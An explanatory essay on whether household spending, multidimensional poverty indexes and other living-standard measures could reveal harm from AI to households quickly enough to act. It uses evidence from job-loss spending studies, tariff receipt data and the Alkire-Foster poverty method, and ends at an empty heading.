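# Which living-standard measures would detect harm from AI early enough to act

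## What early warning requires of a measure, and how AI could lower living standards

A living-standard measure is a statistic about how well people live, rather than how much an economy produces. Governments and researchers have published such statistics for decades, including what households spend, how many people lack schooling or decent housing, how people divide up their day, and how satisfied they say they are. If AI lowers some people's living standards while total output grows, at least one of these measures ought to show it, but the warning is useful only if it comes while there is still time to help. Most of the measures were designed to give an accurate picture of a year or a decade, not a quick one.

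Some economists would rather watch employers' payroll records and logs of AI use. These are upstream indicators, which record something that happens before living standards change, such as a firm hiring fewer people. They arrive sooner but are less informative about how people are living.

### Why output figures cannot answer the question

Gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what an economy produces, is the measure governments already watch most closely, but it could rise while AI harms living standards. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the AI developer Anthropic's research institute, models three paths for the US economy up to 2030. On the extreme path, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work. GDP then grows by 15 percent a year, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, and labour's share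 of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. This path is an illustration, not a forecast, but a finance minister on it who looked only at GDP would see rapid growth and miss the harm to workers.

*Making AI Count* (Coyle and Poquiz, 2025) argues that measured output can also fall while people become better off. If a chatbot sorts patients accurately by urgency, for example, clinics may bill for fewer consultations, which lowers recorded output even though patients are treated no worse. So whether GDP rises or falls is not enough to show whether AI is doing harm.

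Much of what AI does for households never enters the national accounts. Coyle and Poquiz estimated that in May 2025 only about 3 percent of ChatGPT's 400 million weekly users paid for it. AI also moves work between the market and the home. Under economists' "third-party criterion", an activity counts as production, not leisure, if you could in principle get someone else to do it for you. Filling in a government form is therefore production whether an adviser does it for a fee or you do it yourself with a chatbot, but GDP includes only the adviser's fee. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) pointed out in *AI, household time, and productivity* that an innovation that shifts work into the home can therefore appear to reduce productivity.

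In a column for the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), Coyle called GDP growth at best a lagging indicator of structural change, since steam power and electricity took decades to show up in official figures. Part of the delay is bureaucratic, because statisticians have to update their categories, surveys and sometimes concepts before the figures reflect a changed economy.

Coyle worries mainly about uncounted benefits, whereas the concern here is uncounted harm, but the same gaps in measurement hide both. Brookings' *Counting AI* lists lost privacy and greater exposure to cyberattack among the costs that the national accounts leave out. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), Coyle defined economic value by whether it meets people's needs, and called it "a moral metric, not a technical one". That definition applies to harms as well as benefits, so detecting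 harm from AI requires collecting data about people.

### Four families of measure

Household spending is the family of measures closest to ordinary economics. It is meant to capture consumption, the value of the goods and services a household uses in a period, which statisticians usually approximate by what the household spends. A typical item is the amount a household paid for electricity over the past three months. A household that pays $60 more for the same electricity has spent more but lives no better, so analysts have to adjust for price changes before they can use the figure to judge living standards.

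Multidimensional poverty means being deprived in several areas of life at once, such as health, schooling and housing. Statisticians count it by fixed rules. Under the best-known international index, a household is deprived in schooling if no member old enough to have completed six years of school has done so. That rule suits poor countries. A version for a rich country might count a household as deprived if anyone in it went without medical care in the past year because of the cost.

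Time-use statistics describe how people divide the day between paid work, unpaid work, care, leisure and sleep. Most come from diaries. In the American Time Use Survey, an interviewer asks respondents to list what they did the previous day, starting at four in the morning. National averages from these diaries change very little. Coyle and colleagues found that most detailed activities shifted by around five minutes over the two decades to 2024.

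Subjective wellbeing is people's own report of how their lives are going (life evaluation) or of how they feel (affect). The standard life-evaluation question asks people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from zero (the worst possible life) to ten (the best), and to say which step they stand on now. An affect question might ask whether they felt worried for much of yesterday.

### Lag, granularity, attribution and manipulability

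Lag is the time from the start of a harm to the moment a decision-maker can see it in a published number. Suppose that in January an insurer stops replacing the claims clerks who leave, and someone who would have got one of those jobs stays out of work. The household lives on savings until April, when it starts to cut back. In July an interviewer asks what it spent over the past three months, and the statistical agency publishes the year's results in September of the following year. The lag from January is twenty months, not counting the time a government then needs to decide what to do. The agency could shorten the lag by publishing faster or interviewing more often, but neither would remove the three months in which the household's spending looked normal. The length of that initial delay depends on what a measure records, and it is the main reason to expect some families of measures to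 move before others.

Granularity is how small a group, place or period a measure can describe reliably. Harm to a small group may not show up in an average. In August 2026, for example, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement in payroll data, but it also reported that an AI employment gap for young workers had widened to 19 percent.

Attribution means showing that AI caused a change, rather than interest rates, trade or anything else. In the February speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) said that US job creation had been near zero over the previous year. Growth in the labour force had also been near zero, and an economy with few new workers creates few new jobs with or without AI, so weak job creation does not by itself show that automation had begun.

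Researchers usually try to separate the causes with a score for AI exposure, which measures how far AI can do, or already does, an occupation's tasks. If exposed occupations fare worse than others, AI is more likely to be the cause. But there are many such scores, and they can disagree. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five of them, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘We are driving in the fog’* (2026). Two use records of what workers do with the AI systems Claude and Copilot, one uses experts' judgement of what AI could do, one has ChatGPT rate its own usefulness, and one counts mentions of AI skills in job advertisements. The five disagree most about telemarketers, tax preparers and writers, which are the jobs people most want to flag.

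Manipulability is how easily someone can move a measure without changing what it is meant to measure. If a town received extra money whenever its average answer to the ladder question fell below five, residents would soon learn to give lower answers, even if their lives had not got worse. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, says that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. Some police forces, for example, have reclassified crimes to meet their targets. Early-warning measures are prone to this problem because they are meant to trigger action when they move.

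### Where the US economy stands

Four economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, wrote the fullest official review, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judged the effects on the labour market so far to be "small and somewhat mixed". They saw some effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and expected most of the transition to lie ahead. Investment in data centres has climbed steeply, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Productivity has picked up, mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. Another group of Fed economists had reached much the same view in July in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), which described a building phase rather than the start of broad displacement of workers.

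The clearest effect on household budgets in the review is higher prices. Demand from data centres has raised the price of memory chips, software has also become more expensive, and together these increases raised headline inflation. Harm from AI may therefore appear in prices before it appears in the unemployment rate. The review also lags behind developments in AI. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026 and published on 12 November, and the models that firms could buy improved in between.

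If the damage so far is small, the case for acting quickly rests on what may come next. On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed a three-point statement, announced in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They wrote that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that the resulting transformation could be larger than the Industrial Revolution and happen much faster. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities, and called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to act now to understand and steer the change. Anton Korinek, one of the four organisers, said that societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but may have only a few years to adapt to AI. If he is right, a twenty-month lag uses up much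 of the time available.

The list grew to nearly 2,000 names within days, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*. John Cochrane of Stanford's Hoover Institution objected sharply, asking how policymakers could steer AI "before they have any idea what they're doing", and was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed, argued that the industry's present course amounts to a plan for displacing people from meaningful work, so redirecting it comes first. Cochrane objects to steering AI, not to measuring its effects, and if ignorance is the danger, his objection supports better measurement. The disagreement returns when anyone proposes a trigger, a rule fixed in advance that starts a policy when an indicator crosses a threshold.

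### How AI could lower living standards

Lost work is the most discussed way AI could lower living standards, and it may be hard to notice. Soto and colleagues cite early evidence that AI affects young workers more through slower hiring than through layoffs. A layoff leaves traces, such as a severance payment or a claim for unemployment benefit, but a graduate who can't find a job may leave none, and also misses the learning that a first job provides.

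Pay growth can slow while employment looks healthy. The Star's *Fed races to adapt to AI promises and pitfalls for jobs, inflation* (2026) reports that Krishna Guha of the investment firm Evercore ISI expects workers to lose bargaining power, stay in their jobs and accept smaller raises. Guha thinks this would lower the natural rate of unemployment, roughly the rate at which an economy in balance settles. This is one analyst's forecast, but it describes a harm that would make a standard labour-market indicator look better.

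Higher prices affect even people whose jobs AI never touches. The Richmond Fed cites figures showing that data centres consumed over a quarter of Virginia's electricity, and it describes strained supply and disrupted utility markets in such places. It is harder to determine how much of any one household's bill comes from AI. Fraud, like a price rise, leaves people with less to spend, but it affects only a few at a time. *The Hidden Costs of AI for American Households* (Bharwani, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a report from the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative, puts the cost of online scams and cybercrime to Americans at $148 billion in 2025. That figure covers all such crime, and AI's share of it is unknown, though cloned voices and faked video plainly help scammers.

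Algorithmic pricing, in which software sets a price for each customer, makes some customers pay more and makes this harder to detect in the statistics. Coyle and Poquiz observe that if an airline adjusts its fares to each person's browsing history, it is difficult to say what the average fare is. Analysts need average prices to estimate consumption from spending data.

AI could also make a job harder without changing its hours or pay. For example, software at a call centre might take the easy calls and leave staff with eight hours of angry callers. Public agencies can also harm people directly when they let software decide who receives benefits. Australia's Robodebt scheme did so without AI, using a crude automated calculation that spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights, and it billed many who owed nothing. The victims of such errors are a small share of a national population,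 and many have no savings to fall back on.

People can worry about AI before they lose anything. When Korinek and colleagues asked US adults what they expected from AI, the median answers matched a scenario in which cognitive employment falls 4 percent by 2030. People who expect this may already feel worse. Evidence on AI and mental health is weaker than it looks. Bharwani and colleagues cite a finding that adults who use AI daily are 30 percent more likely to have at least moderate depression than adults who never use it, but depressed people may turn to chatbots more often.

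Each route suggests a family that should move first. The pairings below are guesses from the mechanism, for the evidence to confirm or overturn.

| Route of harm | Family expected to move first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | Time use | Paid hours vanish from the diary at once, while savings hold up spending |
| Slower hiring | Subjective wellbeing | The jobseeker's day may not change, but hopes do |
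| Lower pay | Household spending | Hours stay the same and budgets tighten gradually |
| Dearer electricity, algorithmic pricing | Household spending, after removing price changes | The same money buys less |
| Fraud | Subjective wellbeing | Distress is immediate, and savings may absorb the loss |
| More intense work | Subjective wellbeing | A diary records eight hours of work either way |
| Wrongful benefit decisions | Multidimensional poverty | Families without savings soon go without food, heating or care |
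| Worry about AI | Subjective wellbeing | The feeling is itself the harm |

The row on layoffs is the most open to doubt. People who fear for their jobs often start saving while they are still employed, and if enough of them do, household spending could fall before the layoffs rather than months after.

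## The case for watching household spending

Suppose a bookkeeper who earns and spends $4,000 a month loses her job. She draws $1,800 in unemployment benefit, takes $1,000 from savings and puts $400 on a credit card, so she can still spend $3,200. Her income has fallen by more than half, but her spending by only a fifth. Some economists consider spending the better guide to how she is living, because it reflects her benefits, savings and ability to borrow.

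US evidence supports watching spending, at least for poor households. Meyer and Sullivan (2003), in *Measuring the Well-Being of the Poor Using Income and Consumption*, compared low reported income and low reported consumption with other signs of hardship, and found that consumption was more closely linked to wellbeing. Their follow-up, *Further Results on Measuring the Well-being of the Poor* (2011), partly explains why. The poorest households report spending more than they earn, which suggests that they leave some income out, and their under-reporting of government benefits is high and rising. Angus Deaton made a similar case in *The Analysis of Household Surveys* (1997) for poor countries, where a farmer may earn almost all of the year's income at harvest but has to feed a family all year.

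Income does have practical advantages over spending. People find it easier to report, and Meyer and Sullivan acknowledge that income data come from much larger samples, which matters when the group at risk is small.

Spending should also reflect what people expect. Under the standard theory, the permanent income hypothesis, households base their spending on what they expect to earn over many years, not on this month's pay. A translator who expects to lose her work to AI next year should therefore cut back now, which would make spending a good early warning. But the theory also implies that people caught by surprise will use savings and credit to keep their spending steady.

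### Where spending figures come from

The Consumer Expenditure Surveys are the main official source on US household spending. In one, an interviewer asks each household four times, at three-month intervals, about large or regular payments such as rent and car loans. In the other, households keep a two-week diary of everything they buy, which captures groceries and other small purchases that people soon forget. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *BLS handling of missing data to produce 2025 consumer spending estimates* (2026) puts the average household's spending in 2024 at $78,535, about a fifth of it from the diaries.

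About 20,000 households give interviews and 11,000 keep diaries. These samples are large enough for national averages but too small for reliable monthly figures on each item in each area. When the Bureau needs such figures for one of its price indexes, it divides the national total among areas using a full year of data, which would hide most of a sudden local fall. The results also arrive late. The Bureau scheduled its 2025 results for 29 October 2026, so a cut in a household's spending in January 2025 would appear almost 22 months later. Those results also lack two months of interviews because of a government shutdown.

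The national accounts contain a faster figure, personal consumption expenditures, which comes out monthly. It is also broader, because it includes spending on a household's behalf, such as employer-paid health insurance. Statisticians build it mostly from what businesses sell, so it doesn't show who the buyers were. *Have U.S. consumers gone “K-shaped”?* (Horwich, 2026), a review for the Minneapolis Fed, reports that the survey total has fallen to less than 60 percent of the national accounts figure. A government prototype combines the two sources to show how spending divides between rich and poor, but its data stop at 2023.

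Private records are faster still. The model for this is the tracker that Raj Chetty and colleagues launched in 2020, which published daily card spending by county and by neighbourhood income in close to real time. The Bank of America Institute (2026) now publishes similar data each month on the bank's own customers. In its February report, card spending rose 0.3 percent over the year to January for lower-income households and 2.5 percent for higher-income ones. Card data miss most rent payments, and the bank's data also leave out people who bank elsewhere.

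Market-research firms collect shoppers' receipts, which show what people bought and at what price. *The Slow Climb* (Hacıoğlu-Hoke, Malladi and Feler, 2026) used item-level retail data to track the effect of tariffs on prices up to December 2025. It was published on 5 March 2026, about nine weeks after the period ended.

### What happens to spending after a job loss

The best month-by-month evidence comes from bank accounts. Ganong and Noel (2019), in *Consumer Spending During Unemployment*, studied 182,361 households with accounts at JPMorgan Chase that began receiving unemployment benefits between January 2014 and June 2016. Surveys can't easily match this sample because few people are unemployed at any one time. Ganong and Noel note that a well-known survey study from 1997 had only 1,600 households. They looked mainly at nondurable spending, such as groceries, fuel, restaurant meals and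 clothes, and compared it with spending by employed households.

Monthly spending fell by 6 percent when unemployment began, then by less than 1 percent a month while benefits lasted. When benefits ran out, after six months in most of the states studied, it fell by another 12 percent, more than in all the earlier months combined. People cut necessities, including groceries and medical co-payments. Their spending stayed low for at least five more months, so they were not just using up supplies they already had.

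Data from two states help to show that changes in income drive the pattern. Florida's benefits were smaller, and spending there fell by more than average at the start. The benefits also lasted only four months, and the second drop came when they ended instead of at six months. In New Jersey, many workers got their last pay cheque and first benefit payment in the same week. This briefly raised average income, and spending rose with it before falling back.

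Unemployment insurance therefore delays most of the fall in spending until the benefits run out. After a wave of layoffs in January, spending would fall slightly almost at once and much more in the summer. By then some of the unemployed would have found work, and the rest would have been without a job for half a year. Savings also weaken the signal, because households with more cash relative to their usual spending cut back less at both points. Few of the unemployed households studied had much to fall back on, though, and the median household had $1,250 in its current account.

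Some of the first drop in spending does not reflect hardship, because people who stop working also stop buying petrol for the commute. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Unemployment and models of U.S. consumption*, which discusses an earlier draft of the study, notes that no longer having such costs could explain about a quarter of the drop.

Even a sharp fall in spending among the unemployed barely changes the national total. If 1 percent of households lost a job to AI and each cut its spending by 6 percent, total spending would fall by about 0.06 percent. To detect the fall, an analyst has to find those households and follow their spending. Ganong and Noel found unemployed households by looking for benefit payments, but that method would miss graduates who never get a first job, because they usually receive no unemployment benefit. Bank records could in principle show that a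 graduate has not started receiving a salary, but an analyst would have to look for that specifically.

### Whether people cut back in advance

The same study is evidence against the idea that spending falls before harm arrives. The end of unemployment benefits is about as predictable as a loss of income can be, so households that looked ahead would save for it in the preceding months. On average, households did not save enough to avoid a sudden drop in spending. Ganong and Noel's model fits the data only if about a third of the people whose benefits run out are so focused on the present that they spend roughly what they receive each month.

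A Boston Fed paper, *Impact of Occupational Unemployment Risk on Household Spending*, tested anticipation more directly. It used two household surveys, one of them the Consumer Expenditure Surveys, to test whether people spend less when unemployment risk rises in their occupation. It found no significant effect on spending on groceries, restaurants, recreation or discretionary items, even during the Great Recession, when unemployment in some occupations rose steeply. The estimates were imprecise, so a limited effect remains possible. Still, someone looking for AI harm would want to run a similar test, since AI exposure scores also work by occupation, and here two standard surveys could not detect a response even in a severe downturn.

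Workers who worry about AI do not seem to be building up savings either. Chapleau, Cooper and Hagler (2026), in *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations*, analysed survey answers from December 2024 and December 2025. Workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely than others to expect to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. One explanation the economists offer is that these workers may already have been short of money. However, the survey recorded expectations, which may differ from what people actually do.

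As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study of spending by households exposed to generative AI. The nearest substitute is a study of lorry and other professional drivers facing self-driving cars. Salman (2026), in *Essays in Household Finance*, examined 2,365 US households headed by someone in a driving job. The study compared households in areas with many Facebook ties to places where the robotaxi company Waymo was testing with households in areas with fewer such ties. After Waymo opened public trials in San Francisco in August 2021, total spending on everyday goods did not differ detectably between the two groups, but spending on alcohol and tobacco did, rising by $2.60 a month, or 15 percent, in the more exposed group. Salman reads this as a sign of anxiety.

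The null result on total spending is fairly informative because the margin of error rules out a relative fall of more than about 2.5 percent. If these drivers cut back on everyday goods out of fear, they did not cut back by much. The alcohol and tobacco result is intriguing but harder to use. Salman found no similar rise in other occupations, which supports his reading, but people drink and smoke more for many reasons, so an official who saw cigarette sales rise would not first suspect Waymo as the cause.

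### What receipts revealed about the 2025 tariffs

Research on a much larger shock to household budgets, the broad tariffs that the United States imposed from February 2025, shows what good spending data can do. *Paying More and Buying Less* (Hacıoğlu-Hoke and Feler, 2026) studied how households responded to the tariffs. It used data from 126,448 households that shared their purchases through an app throughout 2024 and 2025, by photographing receipts or linking their email and shopping accounts.

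They gave each type of product an exposure score, the tariff rate multiplied by the share of US purchases that is imported. With a 10 percent tariff, electronics (about 90 percent imported) would score 9 and dairy products (about 10 percent imported) would score 1. They compared products with high and low scores before and after February 2025. For each extra point of exposure, prices rose by 0.20 percent and inflation-adjusted spending fell by 0.63 percent. Average exposure rose by about 6 points, so in a typical affected category prices rose by about 1.2 percent and spending fell by about 3.9 percent. The standard errors imply a fall in spending of between 2.3 and 5.5 percent.

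A receipt panel of this size can therefore detect a change of a few percent and show which households bear the cost. Hacıoğlu-Hoke and Feler estimated that higher prices cost low-income households about 0.19 percent of their income and high-income households 0.02 percent. The fall in spending appeared from June or July 2025, four or five months after the tariffs began. They attributed the delay to shops raising prices gradually, so faster data would not have removed it.

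Repeating this for AI would be harder. The two economists knew from customs records which products faced a tariff, how large it was and when it started. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, only conflicting exposure scores. The receipts also cover only about 20 percent of household consumption. They leave out rent, utilities and most services, so if a nearby data centre raised a family's electricity bill, the family's receipts would show no change unless it bought less of something else.

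Spending fell by three times as much as prices rose. The August 2026 revision of *Paying More and Buying Less* concludes that the loss of real income explains at most a third of the fall. It attributes the rest to pessimism about the economy, because households with a gloomier outlook moved their spending towards essentials. Middle-income households made most of the cuts, all of which were in non-essential goods.

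This fits the Boston Fed result if people respond more to news about the whole economy than to the risk in their own line of work, a possibility the Boston Fed paper raises. A general scare about AI might then reduce spending before many people had lost their jobs. But spending would fall among plumbers as well as paralegals, so the figures would not show whose jobs were in danger.

### Why the total can hide the harm

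Total household spending mostly reflects how rich households are doing, because they do so much of it. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's, that spending by the top fifth of households grew by 4 percent after inflation in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while spending by the other 80 percent did not grow. The top fifth accounts for about 57 percent of consumption, according to the Dallas Fed economists Hoham and Yang in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*. Together, the two estimates imply that total spending grew by around 2.3 percent. It would still have grown if the other 80 percent had cut their spending by 3 percent.

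Hoham and Yang also simulated bad outcomes for 2026. When unemployment rose from 4 to 6 percent, total consumption fell only slightly, partly because benefits cushioned the loss. When the return on assets dropped to zero for a year, consumption fell much more. A weak job market affected total consumption less when the rich accounted for more of it. If AI pushed up share prices while it displaced clerks, total spending might well rise.

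The obvious remedy is to look at income groups separately, but the available sources disagree about how much each group spends. In Horwich's review, the top tenth of households accounts for more than 45 percent of spending according to Moody's but 23 percent according to the Consumer Expenditure Surveys. Moody's infers each group's spending by subtracting its estimated saving from its estimated income. The official surveys probably err in the other direction and understate the top tenth's share, since Hoham and Yang find that they miss a good deal of income at the top.

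Even the faster sources conflict. Among Bank of America's customers, a gap in spending growth between income groups opened in mid-2025, and spending by the lowest-income third shrank for a time. The New York Fed, using receipts from 200,000 households, found no wide gap that year. Someone watching only the Bank of America data would have seen a warning about poorer households that was missing from the New York Fed data.

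Income is also a poor stand-in for exposure to AI. In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) counted 6.1 million US workers, mostly in clerical and administrative work, who are highly exposed to AI and have little capacity to adapt if they lose their jobs. If many of them also have little saved, their spending should fall soon after a layoff, whereas a programmer with a year's pay saved might not cut back for months. Spending data would then give the earliest warning about the people who most need help, but only if someone sorted the accounts by occupation or former employer. This seems feasible, since Ganong and Noel could identify employers from an anonymised code on each salary payment.

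### What free AI services are worth

Spending data also miss benefits that cost nothing. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. For a free chatbot, the surplus is the whole value. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates the yearly surplus from generative AI in the United States at $116 billion in July 2025 and $183 billion in July 2026. Very little of this appears in bank records. The Bank of America Institute found that only about 3 percent of the bank's households paid for AI services in 2026, with a median payment of $20 as of February.

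The Stanford researchers asked people whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum such as $10 or $100. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average user wanted $98 in July 2025. Multiplying that by 98 million adult users and twelve months gives the figure of about $116 billion. By March 2026 the average had risen to $124.50 and the number of users to 115 million. The value per user fell a little between March and July, but the total grew because more people were using AI.

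Watching household spending could cause false alarms. If a family stops paying a tutor because a chatbot helps with the homework just as well, its spending falls but the family is no worse off. An analyst who saw thousands of such cases might mistake them for hardship.

For most people, though, the sums are small. The median user in March 2026 wanted only $11.40 to go without AI for a month. That is about $137 a year, less than 0.2 percent of what the average household spends. An unrecorded gain of that size would not make up for even the 6 percent fall in spending that follows a job loss. Because the median is so low, a minority who value AI very highly account for most of the total, and some of them may be no better off than before they had it. People who use AI at work value it more, and a copywriter who needs a chatbot to keep up with her colleagues would want a lot of money to give it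 up, even if she was just as happy before any of them had one.

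## The case for counting deprivations

Suppose an accounts clerk loses her job to AI, and her family draws on savings to keep spending $5,000 a month. The family also loses the health insurance her employer paid for. When her son breaks his arm, they skip the follow-up appointments. A spending survey would show no change in how the family lives, but a survey that covered insurance and missed care would show both losses.

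The philosophical case for counting deprivations, meaning shortfalls below a fixed minimum, comes from the economist Amartya Sen. From a 1979 lecture onwards, Sen argued that what matters is people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be, such as staying healthy or getting an education. Money helps, but how much depends on the person and the place. A wheelchair user may need more money than her neighbour to get to the same shops, and extra income is little use to a family whose only nearby school has closed. Sen's followers therefore check for deprivations directly.

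Multidimensional poverty indexes also measure who suffers several deprivations at once. Two towns of 100 people could each have 10 people behind on rent, 10 short of food and 10 without health insurance. In one town these could be 30 different people, and in the other the same 10. The towns' averages would be identical, but the second town would have a group in much deeper trouble. An analyst can tell the towns apart only by knowing which deprivations fall on the same household. Kovesdi and Alkire (2026), in *Measuring Multidimensional Poverty*, explain that the indexes therefore normally take all their data from a single survey. This makes them slow, because analysts can't simply add this month's eviction records to this month's insurance records.

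### The Alkire-Foster method

In 2011, Sabina Alkire and James Foster published the standard method for counting overlapping deprivations. The analyst chooses a list of indicators and sets a cutoff for each, such as being at least one month behind on rent. Each indicator gets a weight, and the weights add up to one. A household's deprivation score is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which it is deprived. Everyone in the household counts as poor if the score reaches a second threshold, the poverty cutoff, written *k*.

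The headcount, H, is the share of people who are poor. The intensity, A, is the average score among the poor. The index, M0, is H × A, which equals the average score across the whole population when everyone who is not poor is given a score of zero.

This example uses an invented index for a rich country, with six indicators weighted one-sixth each: no health insurance, missed medical care, rent arrears, overcrowding, too little food, and a benefit stopped by mistake. The poverty cutoff is one-third, and the example's four households are the same size.

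| Household | Deprivations | Score | Poor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | None | 0 | No |
| Brown | Rent arrears | 1/6 | No |
| Costa | Rent arrears, too little food | 2/6 | Yes |
| Dunn | Rent arrears, no insurance, missed care | 3/6 | Yes |

Two of the four households are poor, so H is 0.5. Their average score, A, is 5/12, or about 0.417, which makes M0 about 0.208. If the Dunns also run short of food, their score rises to 4/6. The headcount stays at 0.5, but A rises to 0.5 and M0 to 0.25. The main advantage of M0 over a simple count of the poor is that it rises when a poor household becomes deprived in another way.

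The effect of a loss on M0 depends on who suffers it. If the Browns had run short of food instead of the Dunns, they would have crossed the poverty cutoff, and M0 would have risen to 0.292, twice the increase caused by the Dunns' loss. If the Adlers had run short instead, M0 would not have changed, because a single deprivation leaves them below the cutoff. The method deliberately excludes such cases, since one missing item may be a choice or a data error. But an early warning should pick up the Adlers, a comfortable family that has just suffered its first loss. A lower cutoff would include them, but it would also include healthy 25-year-olds who chose to go without insurance.

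Intensity also changes how real countries rank. *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025* (Alkire, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares Tanzania, where 47.2 percent of people are poor, with Senegal, where 45.1 percent are. Senegal has the higher index, 0.226 against 0.221, because its poor people are deprived in more things at once.

Choosing the weights involves value judgements, as an essay on the capability approach from BBVA OpenMind acknowledges. The economist Martin Ravallion objected that a single index hides some very uncomfortable ones. In the global index, a child's death counts for as much as lacking electricity, a decent toilet and clean cooking fuel together. Ravallion preferred to publish the indicators side by side. Supporters reply that M0 can be split into the contribution of each indicator, so nobody has to rely on the total alone. For early warning, Ravallion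 seems right that the total is not enough, but separate averages would not distinguish the two towns. An official would want both the separate indicators and a count of households with several deprivations.

### How old the global figures are

The best-known index built this way is the global Multidimensional Poverty Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and Alkire's research centre at Oxford have produced since 2010. It has ten indicators in three equally weighted groups (health, education and living standards), and it classes people as poor if they are deprived in at least one-third of the weighted indicators. The latest edition, UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index*, covers 108 developing countries and finds that 1.2 billion of their people, or 18.9 percent, live in acute poverty.

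The number of people in multidimensional poverty rose by 51.5 million, the first rise since the index began, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). But we can learn little from this about 2026. Of the increase, 15.8 million came from 95 countries with no new survey, where statisticians applied old poverty rates to newer population figures. Only 13 countries had new estimates, and at that pace updating every country would take about eight years. Alkire and colleagues report that in the 2025 edition, the oldest surveys dated from 2013–14 and only 60 of 109 countries had one from 2019–20 or later.

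Even a new survey can reveal a rise in poverty years after it began. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the country's poverty rate on this index rose from 33 percent in 2021 to 38.7 percent in 2024, the equivalent of 17.9 million more poor people. The index recorded the rise in October 2026, so a family that became poor in early 2022 took more than four years to show up in it.

The World Bank has a similar measure, whose latest edition draws on surveys from a seven-year window. It mostly records whether people have access to a service, because the quality of services is hard to compare across countries. It would therefore miss some of the harm AI could do by making services worse. If a school replaced half its teaching with a poor chatbot, its pupils would still be counted as attending school.

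### What a national index can do

Colombia publishes an index of this kind much faster. Its statistical office, DANE, has been responsible for the official index since 2012. DANE's *En 2025, la incidencia de Pobreza Multidimensional en el país* (2026), published on 14 April, reports that the share of people in multidimensional poverty fell from 11.5 percent in 2024 to 9.9 percent in 2025. A hardship that began in January 2025 could therefore appear in a published figure after about 15 months, compared with almost 22 for the US spending surveys.

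The index also covers work. DANE's *Pobreza multidimensional en Colombia 2023* (2024) lists its five dimensions as household education, the conditions of children and young people, health, employment, and housing and public services. DANE's *Pobreza Multidimensional 2025* (2026) gives the example of Yolima, who lives in a household of five. Someone in the household can't read (0.1), someone has been unemployed for a long time (0.1), the adults have little schooling (0.1), a child is out of school (0.05) and the home is overcrowded (0.04). These weights add up to 0.39, above the cutoff of 0.33, so all five people count as poor.

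A laid-off clerk in Bogotá would be much less likely to count. The unemployment indicator applies only after more than twelve months without work. Even if she passed that mark, lost her health insurance and couldn't get treatment when she needed it, her score would be 0.3, below the cutoff, because each deprivation has a weight of 0.1.

The index also misses most people who are short of money. DANE's *En 2025, en el total nacional, la pobreza monetaria fue del 28,0%* (2026) reports that 28.0 percent of Colombians were below the income poverty line in the same year. Even if everyone in multidimensional poverty was also poor by income, the index missed nearly two-thirds of the income-poor. Its defenders could fairly say that it is meant to find a different problem, but people who lose their jobs usually lose income first.

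El Cronista reported that multidimensional poverty in Uruguay fell from 19.9 to 18.7 percent in 2025, mainly because of better housing and basic services. But some of the indicators for work and social protection got worse. Anyone watching for harm from AI would have had to look at those indicators rather than the overall rate.

### Why a laid-off office worker would not count as poor

The global index would do even worse in a rich country. An insurance clerk in Ohio who had lost her job and was three months behind on rent would probably still have electricity, piped water, a flush toilet, a solid floor and a fridge. Her children would still attend school, and her own completed schooling would still count. Her score would be zero, and it might stay at zero even after an eviction if she moved in with her sister.

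This follows from the index's purpose. Kovesdi and Alkire note that in 28 of the countries it covers, fewer than 2 percent of people are poor by its standards. The international surveys it uses lack the data to cover employment. In a pilot with stricter cutoffs, such as requiring piped water inside the home and internet access, measured poverty rose in poorer countries but hardly at all in Europe and Central Asia. Kovesdi and Alkire also reviewed 152 household surveys and concluded that existing data could not support a worldwide index of less acute poverty.

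A rich country trying to detect harm from AI would need indicators that can change within weeks. In the United States, loss of health insurance may be the earliest, because so many people get their insurance through an employer. It would not work as an indicator in Britain, where health care does not depend on having a job. Rent arrears should come later, once savings run out, and food insecurity may follow when a family cuts its grocery bill to pay the rent. Survey questions should cover the past week or month, because an answer about the past year could refer to something that happened before a layoff.

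Wrongly stopped benefits are harder to ask about, because the person who loses a payment may not know whether the decision was correct. Survey respondents can report that a payment stopped or that an agency demanded money back, but only the agency's files, or an independent check of them, can show how many of those decisions were mistakes.

The US Census Bureau already has an index closer to what is needed. Its Multidimensional Deprivation Index covers six areas, including health, housing and economic security, and counts people as deprived if they fall short in at least two. This index would be more likely than the global one to include the clerk in Ohio, but not soon, because it uses the American Community Survey, a very large annual survey whose main results for each year come out the following September.

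### Faster surveys

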